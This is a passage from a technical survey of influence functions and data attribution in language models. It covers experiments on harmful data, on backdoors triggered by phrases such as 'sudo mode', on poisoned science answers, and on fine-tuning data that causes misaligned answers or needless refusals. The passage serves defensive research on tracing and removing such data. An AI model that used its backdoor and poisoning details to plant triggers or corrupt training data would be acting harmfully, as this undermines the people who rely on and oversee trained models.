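Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, first asked whether the scores even point to the right examples. They fine-tuned Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices. Each training set contained distinct groups of examples, and a score counted as correct if the top-ranked example came from the same group as the query. There were three tasks:

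- **Harmful data:** The query was a harmful response, and the training set mixed 20 harmful examples with ordinary ones.
- **Classes:** The training examples covered five emotions, ten ways of transforming a sentence, or ten types of arithmetic problem.
- **Backdoors:** Phrases such as "sudo mode" made the model comply with harmful requests, and the right examples were those with the same phrase as the query.

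The experiment compared gradient similarity, DataInf, and LiSSA (the random approximation of the inverse Hessian that Koh and Liang used) with a baseline called *representation similarity*. The baseline compares the model's internal activations at the last token of the query and of each training example, without using gradients. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama2-7b.

| Task | Gradient similarity | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
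|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 20 of 40 examples | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful data, 20 of 250 examples | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Emotions | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Sentence transformations | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Arithmetic problems | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Backdoors, one phrase | 72.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 100 |
| Backdoors, five phrases | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

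With 20 harmful examples among 250, a random pick would be harmful 8% of the time, so the influence scores were no better than chance. Representation similarity was far better at choosing the top example, but not always at finding the rest. On Mistral, only 16% of the 20 examples that representation similarity ranked highest were harmful.

The test assumes that examples from the query's own group influenced it most, which favours a method based on resemblance. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned new models on the examples each method selected. For emotions and sentence transformations, the examples chosen by representation similarity produced better models. For arithmetic, the examples chosen by every method worked about as well as the full dataset. These results suggest that the selected examples are good to train on, but they don't show what would happen without them.

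Representation similarity also did badly in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), where Yu, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on made-up facts. Only the documents stating a fact could have taught it to the model, and representation similarity was poor at finding those documents in every setting, even with the same layer and token position as in the earlier test.

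### Errors in the inverse Hessian

Li and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor results. The first is that approximations of the inverse Hessian are too inaccurate. They argue that the Hessian of a model fine-tuned with LoRA has low rank, meaning that the loss curves in only a few directions. Damping of $\lambda$ would then give

$$(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\approx\frac{1}{\lambda}I$$

and the influence function would reduce to gradient similarity.

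A low-rank Hessian isn't enough to justify replacing the inverse of the damped Hessian with the identity divided by the damping. If the curvature in one direction is 100 and the damping is 0.1, the true inverse in that direction is about 0.01, but the approximation gives 10. The proof only holds if every curvature is small compared with the damping. The few curved directions are also the ones that matter, because if we replace the Hessian with the average of each training gradient multiplied by its own transpose, every training gradient lies entirely within those directions.

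LiSSA and gradient similarity gave nearly identical results, which seems to support the argument, but Li and colleagues stopped LiSSA after ten corrections, and stopping early has the same effect as heavy damping. DataInf often gave quite different results from gradient similarity, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The approximations may well have been poor, but that would cast doubt on these versions of the influence function, not on the formula itself.

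A better approximation of the Hessian did help Yu and colleagues find influential documents. They removed the documents that ranked highest for a set of factual queries and retrained a language model with eight seeds. When they removed the most documents, the model's accuracy on those facts fell by 7% with rankings from gradient similarity and by 30% with rankings from EK-FAC, a widely used Hessian approximation for large models.

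### Unfinished training

The second explanation is that nobody can be sure when fine-tuning has converged. Li and colleagues found that the influence methods had poor and unstable accuracy across successive checkpoints, while representation similarity stayed accurate. The parameters also kept changing after the loss had levelled off.

This can't fully explain the instability, because the PBRF derivation of the influence function doesn't require finished training. Another possible cause is that scores shrink for examples the model has already fitted. Li and colleagues trained for up to 50 epochs on the mixtures of harmful and ordinary data, which leaves plenty of time for this to happen.

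Yu and colleagues describe the problem precisely. If the model gives the correct token a probability of $p$, the gradient of the usual loss is

$$\nabla L=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{odds}},\qquad L_{\text{odds}}=-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

When the model gives a token probability $p=0.99$, the usual gradient is a hundredth of the gradient of $L_{\text{odds}}$, even if that token states the fact in question. Yu and colleagues switched to $L_{\text{odds}}$ and counted only the ten highest-scored tokens in each document. Removing the top documents then lowered accuracy by 23% when they were ranked by gradient similarity and by 46% when they were ranked by EK-FAC. Most of the improvement came from changing the loss.

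### Parameter changes and behaviour

Li and colleagues' third explanation, which they consider the most fundamental, is that the influence function measures changes in parameters, and these may not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama2-7b on harmless data moved its parameters a distance of 0.13 and changed the success rate of harmful requests by 0.24 percentage points. Fine-tuning it on harmful data moved them the same distance but changed the success rate by 90.71 points.

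But the influence function takes the dot product of the predicted move and the query's gradient rather than using this distance, so direction matters. If the gradient is (1, 0), then to first order a move of (0.13, 0) changes the query's loss by 0.13, while a move of (0, 0.13) doesn't change it. Two moves of equal length can therefore have very different effects without contradicting the formula.

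A better version of the argument is that the loss on a response is a poor proxy for the behaviour of interest. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), including three of the same researchers, took this up in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions, some of which contained a trigger that led to a wrong answer only in certain contexts, while others contained the same trigger in a harmless context. The attack succeeded 80.9% of the time.

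They then ranked the training examples with TracIn and scored how well the ranking placed the poisoned ones at the top. A perfect ranking would score 1, and a random order scored 0.105. TracIn scored 0.481 when it measured each example's effect on the loss of the whole response, and 0.872 when it measured the effect on the model's raw output for the answer token. Representation similarity scored 0.492 and flagged harmless trigger examples twice as often as random selection did.

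Removing the top 10% of examples in the better ranking cut the attack's success to about 5%, with little change in accuracy on clean questions. So deletion can work as predicted in a fine-tuned language model. But the best measure depends on the task. When some training examples had mismatched explanations instead of wrong answers, gradient similarity found them best when it used the loss on the explanation.

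### Deleting, doubling and rewriting

Many behaviours, unlike backdoors, have no obvious source in the training data. Luo and colleagues studied one such behaviour, *abstention*, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer or rests on a false premise. They fine-tuned OLMo2-1B, Qwen3.5-2B, Gemma3-4B and OLMo2-7B on 64,000 instructions with responses. They then used EK-FAC to score each example for its effect on the probability of abstaining on 300 separate questions.

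They took the 1,600 highest-scored examples, which should encourage abstention, and the 1,600 lowest-scored, which should discourage it. Each set was 2.5% of the data. They made one of four changes to a set and retrained from the same starting model, with the data in the same order:

- **Deletion** removed the examples.
- **Doubling** gave their loss twice the weight.
- **Rewriting towards abstention** kept the instruction but replaced the response with one of 80 stock refusals.
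- **Rewriting against abstention** replaced the response with one of 20 stock statements of willingness to comply.

Deleting or doubling influential examples had weak, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Neither changing their weight further nor varying the size of the set between 800 and 3,200 examples produced a steady trend.

Rewriting worked much better, and its effect generally grew with the number of rewritten examples. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after rewriting towards abstention.

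| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scored rewritten | Lowest-scored rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35 | 39 | 43 | 49 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48 | 48 | 56 | 63 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42 | 47 | 63 | 49 |
| OLMo2-7B | 47 | 50 | 60 | 63 |

Rewriting against abstention lowered these figures, again by more than rewriting random examples did. Some of the gain in the table came from models becoming too cautious. For OLMo2-7B, the share of abstentions that were justified fell from 77% to 71% with the highest-scored examples and to 68% with the lowest-scored. But the gains were largest on the types of question used to compute the scores, so the models hadn't simply learned to refuse everything.

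### Useful selection without accurate prediction

These results support the selection of examples but not the effects that the scores predicted for them. If we replace example $z$ with a rewritten version $z'$, the influence function predicts that the loss on a query $q$ will change by

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\big(\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)-\nabla L(z',\hat\theta)\big)$$

The original example's score covers only the first gradient in the brackets. Deleting the example tests that part alone, and doubling it tests the same part with the sign reversed, but neither test confirmed the score. Rewriting the example adds the second gradient, which comes from a response that wasn't in the data when Luo and colleagues computed the scores.

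Suppose deleting a high-scored example would raise the loss on abstaining responses by 1, and deleting a low-scored one would lower it by 1. If adding either instruction paired with a refusal lowers the loss by 10, then replacing the original response with a refusal lowers it by 9 for the high-scored example and by 11 for the low-scored one. Both rewrites help, although the original scores had opposite signs. Rewriting an example with an unrelated instruction might lower the loss by only 3.

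In the experiment, intervening on examples at either end of the ranking worked well. On OLMo2-1B, choosing examples by the absolute value of their scores worked nearly as well as using the sign. A large positive or negative score seems to identify an instruction that is relevant to abstention. One high-scored example asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response declined to give it. A low-scored example asked whether two pieces of music were similar, and the response offered a vague comparison.

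Random examples are a weak baseline, since most instructions have little to do with abstention. Luo and colleagues therefore also selected the examples whose internal representations most resembled those of unanswerable questions. Rewriting these examples to discourage abstention worked about as well as rewriting the influence-selected ones, but rewriting them to encourage it worked much less well, probably because many of their responses were already abstentions. On OLMo2-1B, influence scores also beat TRAK and gradient similarity, which suggests that the Hessian was useful.

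The scores may have had the right signs even though deletion failed. The remaining 62,400 examples may include many that teach the model the same thing, so deleting 1,600 could have a small total effect even if each score correctly predicts the effect of slightly changing an example's weight. Noise could also easily reverse a small effect. Either way, someone who deleted examples based on these scores would not have got the predicted result.

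A second experiment, on refusing dangerous requests, had a similar outcome. OLMo2-7B scored 0.841 on HarmBench, a test of such refusals. Deleting the highest-scored examples lowered this to 0.825, but deleting random ones lowered it to 0.806. Rewriting the highest-scored examples against refusal lowered it to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for random ones. On the harmful requests in another test, WildJailbreak, the same two rewrites gave similar scores, 0.334 and 0.346. Rewriting the highest-scored examples towards refusal lowered the score on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals of harmless questions, from 0.516 to 0.252.

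### When no small set of examples is responsible

Rosser and Lee reported another negative result in July 2026, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They fine-tuned OLMo-3 7B on 25,000 examples and studied seven habits the model showed afterwards, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users their feelings are valid. They removed the 10% or 25% of examples that ranked highest for each habit and retrained. Except for refusals, this generally worked no better than removing random examples.

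They ranked the examples with EK-FAC and three other methods. One used a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in the model's activations. Another used the change in activations during fine-tuning. In the third, a separate language model read and judged every example.

To test the methods, they mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on the mixture made the model give misaligned answers to other questions too. They then removed half the data.

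| How they chose the examples to remove | Financial examples among those removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 97% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC barely beat random removal, and with 800 answers per model the difference could be due to chance. It removed slightly more financial examples than the activation method but had much less effect, so it may have missed the financial examples that most affected the behaviour. This is a failure of the influence scores, because the source of the behaviour was known and could be removed.

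The failure on everyday habits has a different explanation, since the judge failed there too. Fewer than 0.2% of the training examples contained both "valid" and a word such as "feeling" or "concern", but removing 10% of the data didn't make the model tell users less often that their feelings were valid. Training on coding problems alone also produced most of the habits, though not refusal. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model learned these habits before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning only brought them out by making it act as an assistant. If so, almost any fine-tuning data would bring them out, and even perfect influence scores couldn't identify a small set of examples whose removal would prevent them.

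Editing the data can fail for the same reason. Rosser and Lee removed the bold formatting from their training examples, but the retrained model used bold in as many answers as before. Luo and colleagues' rewriting was a stronger intervention because it added responses that demonstrated the desired behaviour.

Rosser and Lee reduced refusal by deleting data, which seems to conflict with the other study's results. But they removed at least 10% of the data, compared with 2.5% in the other study, and their most effective rankings came from the probe and the judge.

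### Using one model's ranking on another

Scoring examples with a small proxy model saves computation, but the model to be fine-tuned may differ from the proxy in family as well as size. Luo and colleagues compared the 1,600 highest-scored and 1,600 lowest-scored examples across their four models. Chance alone would give an overlap of 2.5%. Overlap was highest between the two OLMo2 models, and was higher for their lowest-scored examples (49.5%) than for their highest-scored ones.

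Gemma3-4B's *lowest*-scored examples overlapped with the *highest*-scored examples of the other three models by 12.5% to 15.2%, at least five times the overlap expected by chance. Gemma was also the only model for which rewriting the highest-scored examples ended up working better than rewriting the lowest-scored ones. Luo and colleagues suggest that these two facts may be connected, but the overlap can't establish this.

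They then used the OLMo2-1B ranking to choose which examples to rewrite for the other three models. The effect was sometimes weaker and sometimes stronger than with each model's own ranking, but it usually remained well above that of random selection. A small model may therefore be useful for finding promising examples to rewrite. The result is less relevant to deletion, because if an example's score changes sign between models, rewriting it may still work, but deleting it should have the opposite effect.

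Data selected for ordinary fine-tuning using one model family has also improved models from other families. *LESS* (2024) reports that data chosen with a small model improved larger and different models. In *Learn More, Forget Less* (2025), data chosen using the gradients of Qwen1.5-1.8B improved ChatGLM3-6B and Llama3-8B.

*Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples* (2026) found that examples selected with a Qwen model were no better than a stratified baseline for fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, with a difference of −0.030 over five runs (p = 0.45). Keeping the mixture of data types chosen with Qwen but recomputing the value of each example on Llama turned this into a gain of 0.091 (p = 0.0067). The mixture therefore seems to have been usable on Llama, while the values of individual examples had to be recomputed.

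## Tracing pretraining data whose effect is known

Unlike fine-tuning, pretraining a large language model takes too much computation to repeat hundreds of times, which rules out leave-one-out retraining and the LDS. *LoRIF* (2026) reports a leave-one-out test on GPT-2 small, averaged over random seeds, but the training set had only 1,024 text sequences and the test covered 50 of them.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) note in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that ranking all the pretraining data for one query takes about as much computation as pretraining itself. Researchers have therefore usually scored a sample of the data and judged the scores by whether the top-ranked texts look relevant. Relevance is weak evidence of influence, because a text can be on the right subject without having changed the model's answer.

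### What the 2023 study validated

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, the paper behind Anthropic's shutdown example, applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The researchers checked their scores against the PBRF, not against retraining. They used 500 random training examples at a time, on five small datasets and an 810-million-parameter language model. EK-FAC scores correlated with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA's did, and better than gradient similarity. For the language model, they could only approximate the PBRF, by running an optimiser for many steps.

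They did no such check on their models with 6.4, 22 and 52 billion parameters. For the largest model, they also had to simplify the Hessian further. They had tested this simplification only on the 810-million-parameter model, where it slightly changed the scores. The paper leaves open how well the PBRF describes what happens in training.

The evidence for the larger models was mostly that the top-scoring training sequences were relevant to the query. For six queries that completed famous passages, such as the Gettysburg Address, the top 100 sequences all contained nearly the same passage. This check is useful because the source is unmistakable, but a simple keyword search would probably pass it too. Crowdworkers also read the top sequences for seven queries and found most of them relevant.

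A training sequence's apparent relevance can overstate or understate its real influence. One query to the 810-million-parameter model was a request for a plan to make paperclips, and a highly ranked training sequence was just the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times. Training on that sequence could well make a small model more likely to write "paper", even though the result looks like an error. The researchers usually left out sequences whose influence came from only a handful of tokens because these often seemed irrelevant, but they couldn't tell whether such sequences were mistakes or real influences.

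### Stating a fact and changing an answer

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, avoided sampling. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a web dataset of 160 billion tokens, and scored all 365 million of its passages. Their method, TrackStar, compares two corrected gradients:

$$\text{score}(z,q)=\frac{G(z)\cdot G(q)}{\lVert G(z)\rVert\,\lVert G(q)\rVert},\qquad G(z)=R^{-1/2}P\,\frac{\nabla L(z,\theta)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

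Dividing by $\sqrt V$ scales each gradient entry by its usual size, which the optimiser has already estimated. $P$ is a random projection that compresses the result to 65,536 numbers. $R$ replaces the Hessian. It combines gradients from the training data and the queries, which reduces the effect of features that all the queries share, such as the wording of a question template. Dividing by the lengths of $G(z)$ and $G(q)$ scales the gradients to equal length, as some versions of TracIn do, so the score ranks texts without estimating the size of their effects.

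The main baseline was BM25, a keyword search that ranks texts by how many of the query's words they contain and gives rare words more weight. It doesn't use the model.

Chang and colleagues tested each method on 5,415 facts. They checked whether any of the ten highest-ranked texts stated the fact, and they also computed a *tail-patch score*. For this score, they trained the finished model for one more step on each of the ten texts separately, measured how much the probability of the right answer rose, and averaged the results. In one test, the methods searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, of which only two or three on average stated a given fact.

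| How they chose the sentences | Fact stated in top ten | Rise in probability of the answer (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.3% | 0.41 |
| TrackStar | 49.6% | 0.90 |
| TRAK | 0.1% | −0.02 |
| Sentences known to state the fact | – | 0.52 |

BM25 was much better at finding statements of the fact, but the sentences TrackStar found had more than twice as much effect on the answer as BM25's. They also had more effect than sentences known to state the fact. The results on C4 were similar. BM25 found a statement of the fact in its top ten for 84.5% of the queries and TrackStar for 51.5%, but the answer's probability rose by 0.83 points with BM25 and 2.11 with TrackStar.

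TRAK's failure shows that a method can work when there are few candidate texts and fail when there are many. Earlier tests of fact tracing used only 300 wrong candidates per query. In that setting, Chang and colleagues' version of TRAK did reasonably well, with a mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct text) of 0.401. With 19.6 million candidates, its score fell to 0.001. Chang and colleagues attribute the drop mostly to TRAK's choice of output function and to its not scaling gradients to equal length.

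The training texts that affect a model's answer may not state the fact in question. Someone who wants to change the model's behaviour needs to find these texts, but citing a source or checking a claim requires a text that states the fact. When the model correctly answered that the runner Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, TrackStar's top passage was about a professor who is also called Alemayehu. The model may have guessed the city from the name. Another query asked for the language of the word "Présent", and the model wrongly answered English. One of the top passages for that query repeated that an entry was "only available in English".

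A page can also state the fact but have little influence. This may be because many other pages state it too, or because the model learned it so early that the page's gradient is nearly zero by the end of training.

A near-zero gradient also distorts the tail-patch score, which measures only what the finished model would learn from one more training step on a text. The score favors gradient-based methods, since the product of two gradients approximately predicts the effect of such a step. So TrackStar's advantage is good evidence that it predicts the effect of adding a text, but weaker evidence that it predicts the effect of removing one. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) also uses the tail-patch score, but checks the score by retraining from scratch without the top-ranked texts.

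As models grew and trained for longer, TrackStar got better at finding texts that state a given fact. Chang and colleagues suggest that better models rely more on such texts.

### Facts and procedures

Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC to score 5 million pretraining documents for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They asked each model 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, then looked for the answers in the 500 highest-scoring documents. For the smaller model, these documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and 0%, though its factual questions were more obscure.

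The top documents for the mathematical questions often showed how to do the calculation. For questions about the slope of a line, they included code and formulas for finding slopes, and a document that was influential for one slope question tended to be influential for others. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures and weren't looking up answers.

They acknowledge that the sample may instead have missed rare documents that the models relied on. They consider this unlikely, partly because the sample contained answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but those documents didn't rank highly. Their only retraining test used fine-tuning data, where removing the highest-scored documents lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. The arithmetic models of Lee and colleagues, which couldn't solve two-step problems without worked examples,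 also fit their account. But nobody removed the slope documents from Cohere's pretraining data to see whether the models could still find slopes.

### Following one query through a controlled removal

*Under the Influence*, published in November 2026, tests influence scores on pretraining data that the researchers deliberately removed. They chose a property of the text, such as a grammatical construction, and trained one model on the whole corpus and another on the corpus without the sentences that had that property. If only the first model learned the property, the removed sentences should be responsible, and good influence scores should identify them.

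The researchers trained two models from the same initial parameters, one on the full dataset and one on the dataset with every sentence containing a reflexive pronoun, such as "himself", removed. They then compared the models on pairs of sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and the ungrammatical "The boy hurt herself". They kept a pair as a query only if the full model gave the correct sentence a higher probability than the incorrect one and the filtered model didn't.

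They then scored a sample of 5 million training sentences for their influence on the correct and incorrect sentences in the pair, and subtracted the second score from the first. In an invented example, "He blamed himself" scores 0.30 for the correct sentence and 0.10 for the incorrect one, while "The boy hurt his knee" scores 0.35 and 0.28. The first score alone would rank the knee sentence higher. Subtracting cancels the influence that both versions share, so "He blamed himself" ranks higher, with a difference of 0.20 compared to 0.07. The final measure is precision, the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that have the removed property.

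The researchers used four grammatical phenomena:

- **Reflexives:** "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself".
- **Negative polarity items**, words that usually need a negation or a question: "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore".
- **Quantifiers after "there":** "There are few cars", not "There are all cars".
- ***Wh*-questions:** "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"

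They trained GPT-2 models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The table gives the percentage of sentence pairs that each model got right, first with all the data and then without the property. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Training tokens | Reflexives | Polarity items | "There" quantifiers | *Wh*-questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 million | 58.1 → 61.7 | 34.0 → 18.0 | 91.7 → 68.5 | 21.8 → 12.6 |
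| 130 million | 59.6 → 56.9 | 41.0 → 26.0 | 97.1 → 87.5 | 22.0 → 19.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 74.7 → 30.5 | 73.0 → 46.0 | 98.1 → 93.4 | 39.3 → 27.8 |
| 5.6 billion | 75.0 → 49.9 | 86.0 → 54.0 | 98.1 → 91.3 | 58.7 → 44.5 |

With 1.3 billion tokens or more, removing the property lowered accuracy to about chance or below for everything except the "there" quantifiers. The filter for those sentences caught 78% of them in a sample checked by hand, and the model may have learned the pattern from the ones it missed. The comparison between amounts of training isn't exact, because the researchers used a larger version of GPT-2 for 5.6 billion tokens.

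### How well the scores found the removed sentences

The researchers compared gradient similarity, TrackStar (without the division by $\sqrt V$) and K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC. The next table gives precision for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, the number of queries (pairs that only the full model got right) and the number of pairs that only the filtered model got right.

| Phenomenon | Only full model right | Only filtered model right | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
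|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" quantifiers | 69 | 1 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Polarity items | 33 | 1 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| *Wh*-questions | 191 | 49 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexives | 354 | 103 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC did best on all four phenomena, but TrackStar's precision on *wh*-questions was only 15.4%, less than half that of plain gradient similarity. A method that does well on one kind of grammar can therefore do badly on another, even with the same model and corpus. In a smaller test, raising K-FAC's damping tenfold changed its precision by less than 4 percentage points, so the differences between phenomena don't seem to come from that setting.

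The exact figures depend on how one decides what a model has learned. Longer sentences tend to get lower probabilities, so a second comparison adjusted for length. K-FAC's precision rose to 46.2% for reflexives and fell to 27.5% for polarity items, although only eight polarity queries remained. The three methods ranked in the same order for every phenomenon.

BM25 had perfect precision on reflexives, which isn't surprising because the researchers had found those sentences by searching for the same words. The result also shows a limit of the test, because a huge number of sentences contain "himself" and precision counts them all as correct, however much the model learned from each one. BM25 matched the best influence method on *wh*-questions and did worse on the other two phenomena.

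This limit is clearest in the smallest models. Precision on reflexives was significantly higher for models trained on less text, yet for the model trained on 68 million tokens, removing the reflexives didn't lower accuracy at all. Nearly all the reflexive sentences that K-FAC found for that model contained the same pronoun as the query. As the scores indicated, these sentences may have made "himself" more likely, but the model hadn't learned when to use it.

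Many of the sentences that count as misses were related to the query and could have helped the full model. The one about the boy's knee, for example, also links "boy" to a masculine pronoun. But such sentences weren't always enough on their own. The filtered models trained on 1.3 billion tokens or more also had such sentences in their training data and still did no better than chance on reflexives.

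For reflexives and polarity items, ranking by the correct sentence's score alone gave much lower precision than ranking by the difference between the two scores. Someone investigating an ordinary model reply usually doesn't have a matching wrong version that differs only in the property of interest, so precision in practice could be lower than in the table.

### Why facts were harder

For facts, the researchers used a benchmark of 7,731 relations, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first with three different wordings. They kept facts whose two names appeared together in at least ten training sentences, then removed all of those sentences. If a name was fairly rare, they also removed sentences that mentioned it alone.

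This had much less effect than removing grammar. A model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia was right on 659 of the 3,221 facts that met the condition. The model trained on filtered data was still right on 398 of those 659, perhaps because it could guess from related facts or because the filter had missed unusual forms of a name. It was also right on 158 facts that the first model got wrong. The researchers suggest that removing Warsaw, for example, makes it easier to pick Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. These gains could also be due to chance, because the two models were trained on their data in different orders and the researchers used only one seed. If chance produces as many losses as gains, it could also explain many of the 261 lost facts.

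Precision on the lost facts was at most 26% for the Wikipedia model and 35% for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens of other text. TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind. Both beat BM25, but only because the test subtracted the score for a wrong answer. Subtracting "Paris is in Germany" from "Paris is in France" cancels "Paris", so BM25 searches for "France" alone. BM25 did substantially better with the whole correct sentence, as in a normal keyword search.

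For the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top-ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. About a fifth of these sentences were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these fragments to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight. The same scaling had greatly improved TrackStar on C4, where the problem was long, irrelevant passages. Yu and colleagues also found that distracting documents make attribution less accurate.

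Some of the single-name sentences may be real influences. A model that has often seen "Paris" is more likely to answer "Paris" to any question about a capital. The measure counted these sentences as misses even when the filter had removed them, so it understates how much of the removed data the scores found.

Searching a sample made the task easier, however. For each fact, the researchers added all the relevant sentences to the same 5 million others, which were only about 3% of the corpus. In a search of the whole corpus, they would have to outrank roughly 30 to 40 times as many others. TRAK did far worse with 19.6 million candidates than with 300, which shows how much the number of candidates can matter.

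## Shifts in the training data and in the questions asked

Even when the model and attribution method stay the same, people may change the number of candidate texts, add new training data, correct old data, or ask the model different questions. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (Li, Li and Chen, 2025) addresses changes in the training data mathematically, replacing each influence score with a range meant to hold for every dataset close enough to the original.

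### A guaranteed range for each score

They measure closeness by the *Wasserstein distance*, the least movement needed to turn one dataset into the other, where movement is the share of the data moved times how far it moves. Changing the 6 in the dataset 1, 2, 3, 6 to an 8 moves a quarter of the data by 2, so the distance is 0.5. Deleting the 6 spreads its weight over the other three numbers, which gives a distance of 1.

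For all datasets within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original, the range is

$$\text{score}\pm\varepsilon L$$

where $L$ is the most the score can change per unit of distance. When the loss is convex, $L$ covers two effects of changing the data. The Hessian changes, and the trained parameters move, which changes the gradients of both the query and the training example.

The range omits terms that grow with the square of the distance, so it is reliable only for small changes. For example, in the one-parameter model trained on 1, 2, 3 and 6, with 5 as the query, the 6 has a score of (3 − 5)(3 − 6) = 6 if we leave out the factor $1/n$. Here $L$ is 5, so a distance of 0.5 gives a range from 3.5 to 8.5. Changing the 1 to −1 is a distance of 0.5, but it lowers the parameter to 2.5 and raises the score to 8.75, just outside the range.

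### Why Euclidean distance certified nothing

For neural networks, Li and colleagues worked with TRAK scores in the form

$$\phi(q)^\top Q^{-1}\phi(z)$$

where $\phi$ is an example's gradient and $Q$ is the average over the training data of each gradient multiplied by its own transpose, plus a little damping. They took a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet and trained only its last layer, with 5,130 parameters, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They counted a ranking as certified if the two ranges didn't overlap, because then no dataset within the distance could reverse the order.

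Using ordinary Euclidean distance between gradients certified 0% of pairs, because $Q^{-1}$ greatly magnifies directions in which the training gradients hardly vary. In this network, the largest eigenvalue of $Q$ was about 271,000 times the smallest.

Suppose gradients have two entries, with average squares of 1 and 0.0001. A query and a training image that both have the gradient (1, 0.01) get a score of 2. In a dataset of 100 images, changing one image's gradient from (0, 0.01) to (0, 0.02) lowers that score by about 0.03. Changing another's from (1, 0) to (1.01, 0) moves it the same distance but lowers the score by only 0.0002. A guarantee based on Euclidean distance has to assume the larger effect in every direction, so its ranges become enormous.

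Li and colleagues instead used the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures movement in each direction relative to how much the training gradients vary in it:

$$d(z,z')=\sqrt{(\phi(z)-\phi(z'))^\top Q^{-1}(\phi(z)-\phi(z'))}$$

In the example, the move in the first entry now has a length of 0.01 and the move in the second a length of 1, so their effects per unit of distance are roughly equal. On CIFAR-10, this change lowered $L$ from 77 million to 1 million, and 68.7% of pairs were certified.

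The two percentages describe guarantees of different strengths, because changing the measure leaves the TRAK scores as sensitive as before but changes which datasets count as close. Under the new measure, a small shift in a direction with little variation counts as a large one, so the new guarantee leaves out many of the changes that would disturb the scores most.

### Changes outside the guarantee

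The 68.7% comes without a stated distance, but the formula for $L$ limits how large that distance can be. Let $s(z)=\phi(z)^\top Q^{-1}\phi(z)$, which Li and colleagues call *self-influence*, and let $R$ be the largest $\sqrt{s}$ in the training data. Then

$$L=2R\sqrt{s(q)\,s(z)}$$

A score can't be larger than $\sqrt{s(q)\,s(z)}$, so once $\varepsilon$ reaches $1/(2R)$, every range includes zero and therefore overlaps all the others. If the reported $L$ comes from this formula, $R$ must be at least 71, and nothing can be certified at a distance of 0.007 or more. Replacing one of the 50,000 images can add about 0.003 to the distance, so three replacements that differ greatly from the originals could exceed this limit. Most pairs can be certified only at even smaller distances.

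The proof also assumes that new training examples lie no further out than the existing ones, as measured by $R$. A new kind of image may well break this assumption. Queries unlike the training data cause a similar problem because their self-influence can be huge. Li and colleagues cap it at twice the largest self-influence among the training examples. This makes the range narrower than the proof requires, so the guarantee no longer applies to those queries, although they call the cap conservative.

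For neural networks, the calculation changes $Q$ but keeps every gradient fixed. It therefore applies to recomputing the scores for a slightly different dataset, but not to retraining the network on that dataset, which would change the gradients.

Some changes in the data also depend on the model. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) covers learners whose behaviour affects the data they receive next. Changing one example can then change all the later data, and scores for a fixed dataset leave out this effect.

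The guarantee covers only stability, and retraining gave mixed support for the scores themselves. On MNIST, removing the highest-scored images raised the test loss 2.1 times as fast as removing random ones. But in a CIFAR-10 test with 5,000 training images, removing the highest-scored images didn't consistently lower accuracy. Self-influence was more useful for finding bad labels. When Li and colleagues corrupted 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels, checking the 20% of images with the highest self-influence found 94.1% of the errors.

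### Repeated facts and look-alike documents

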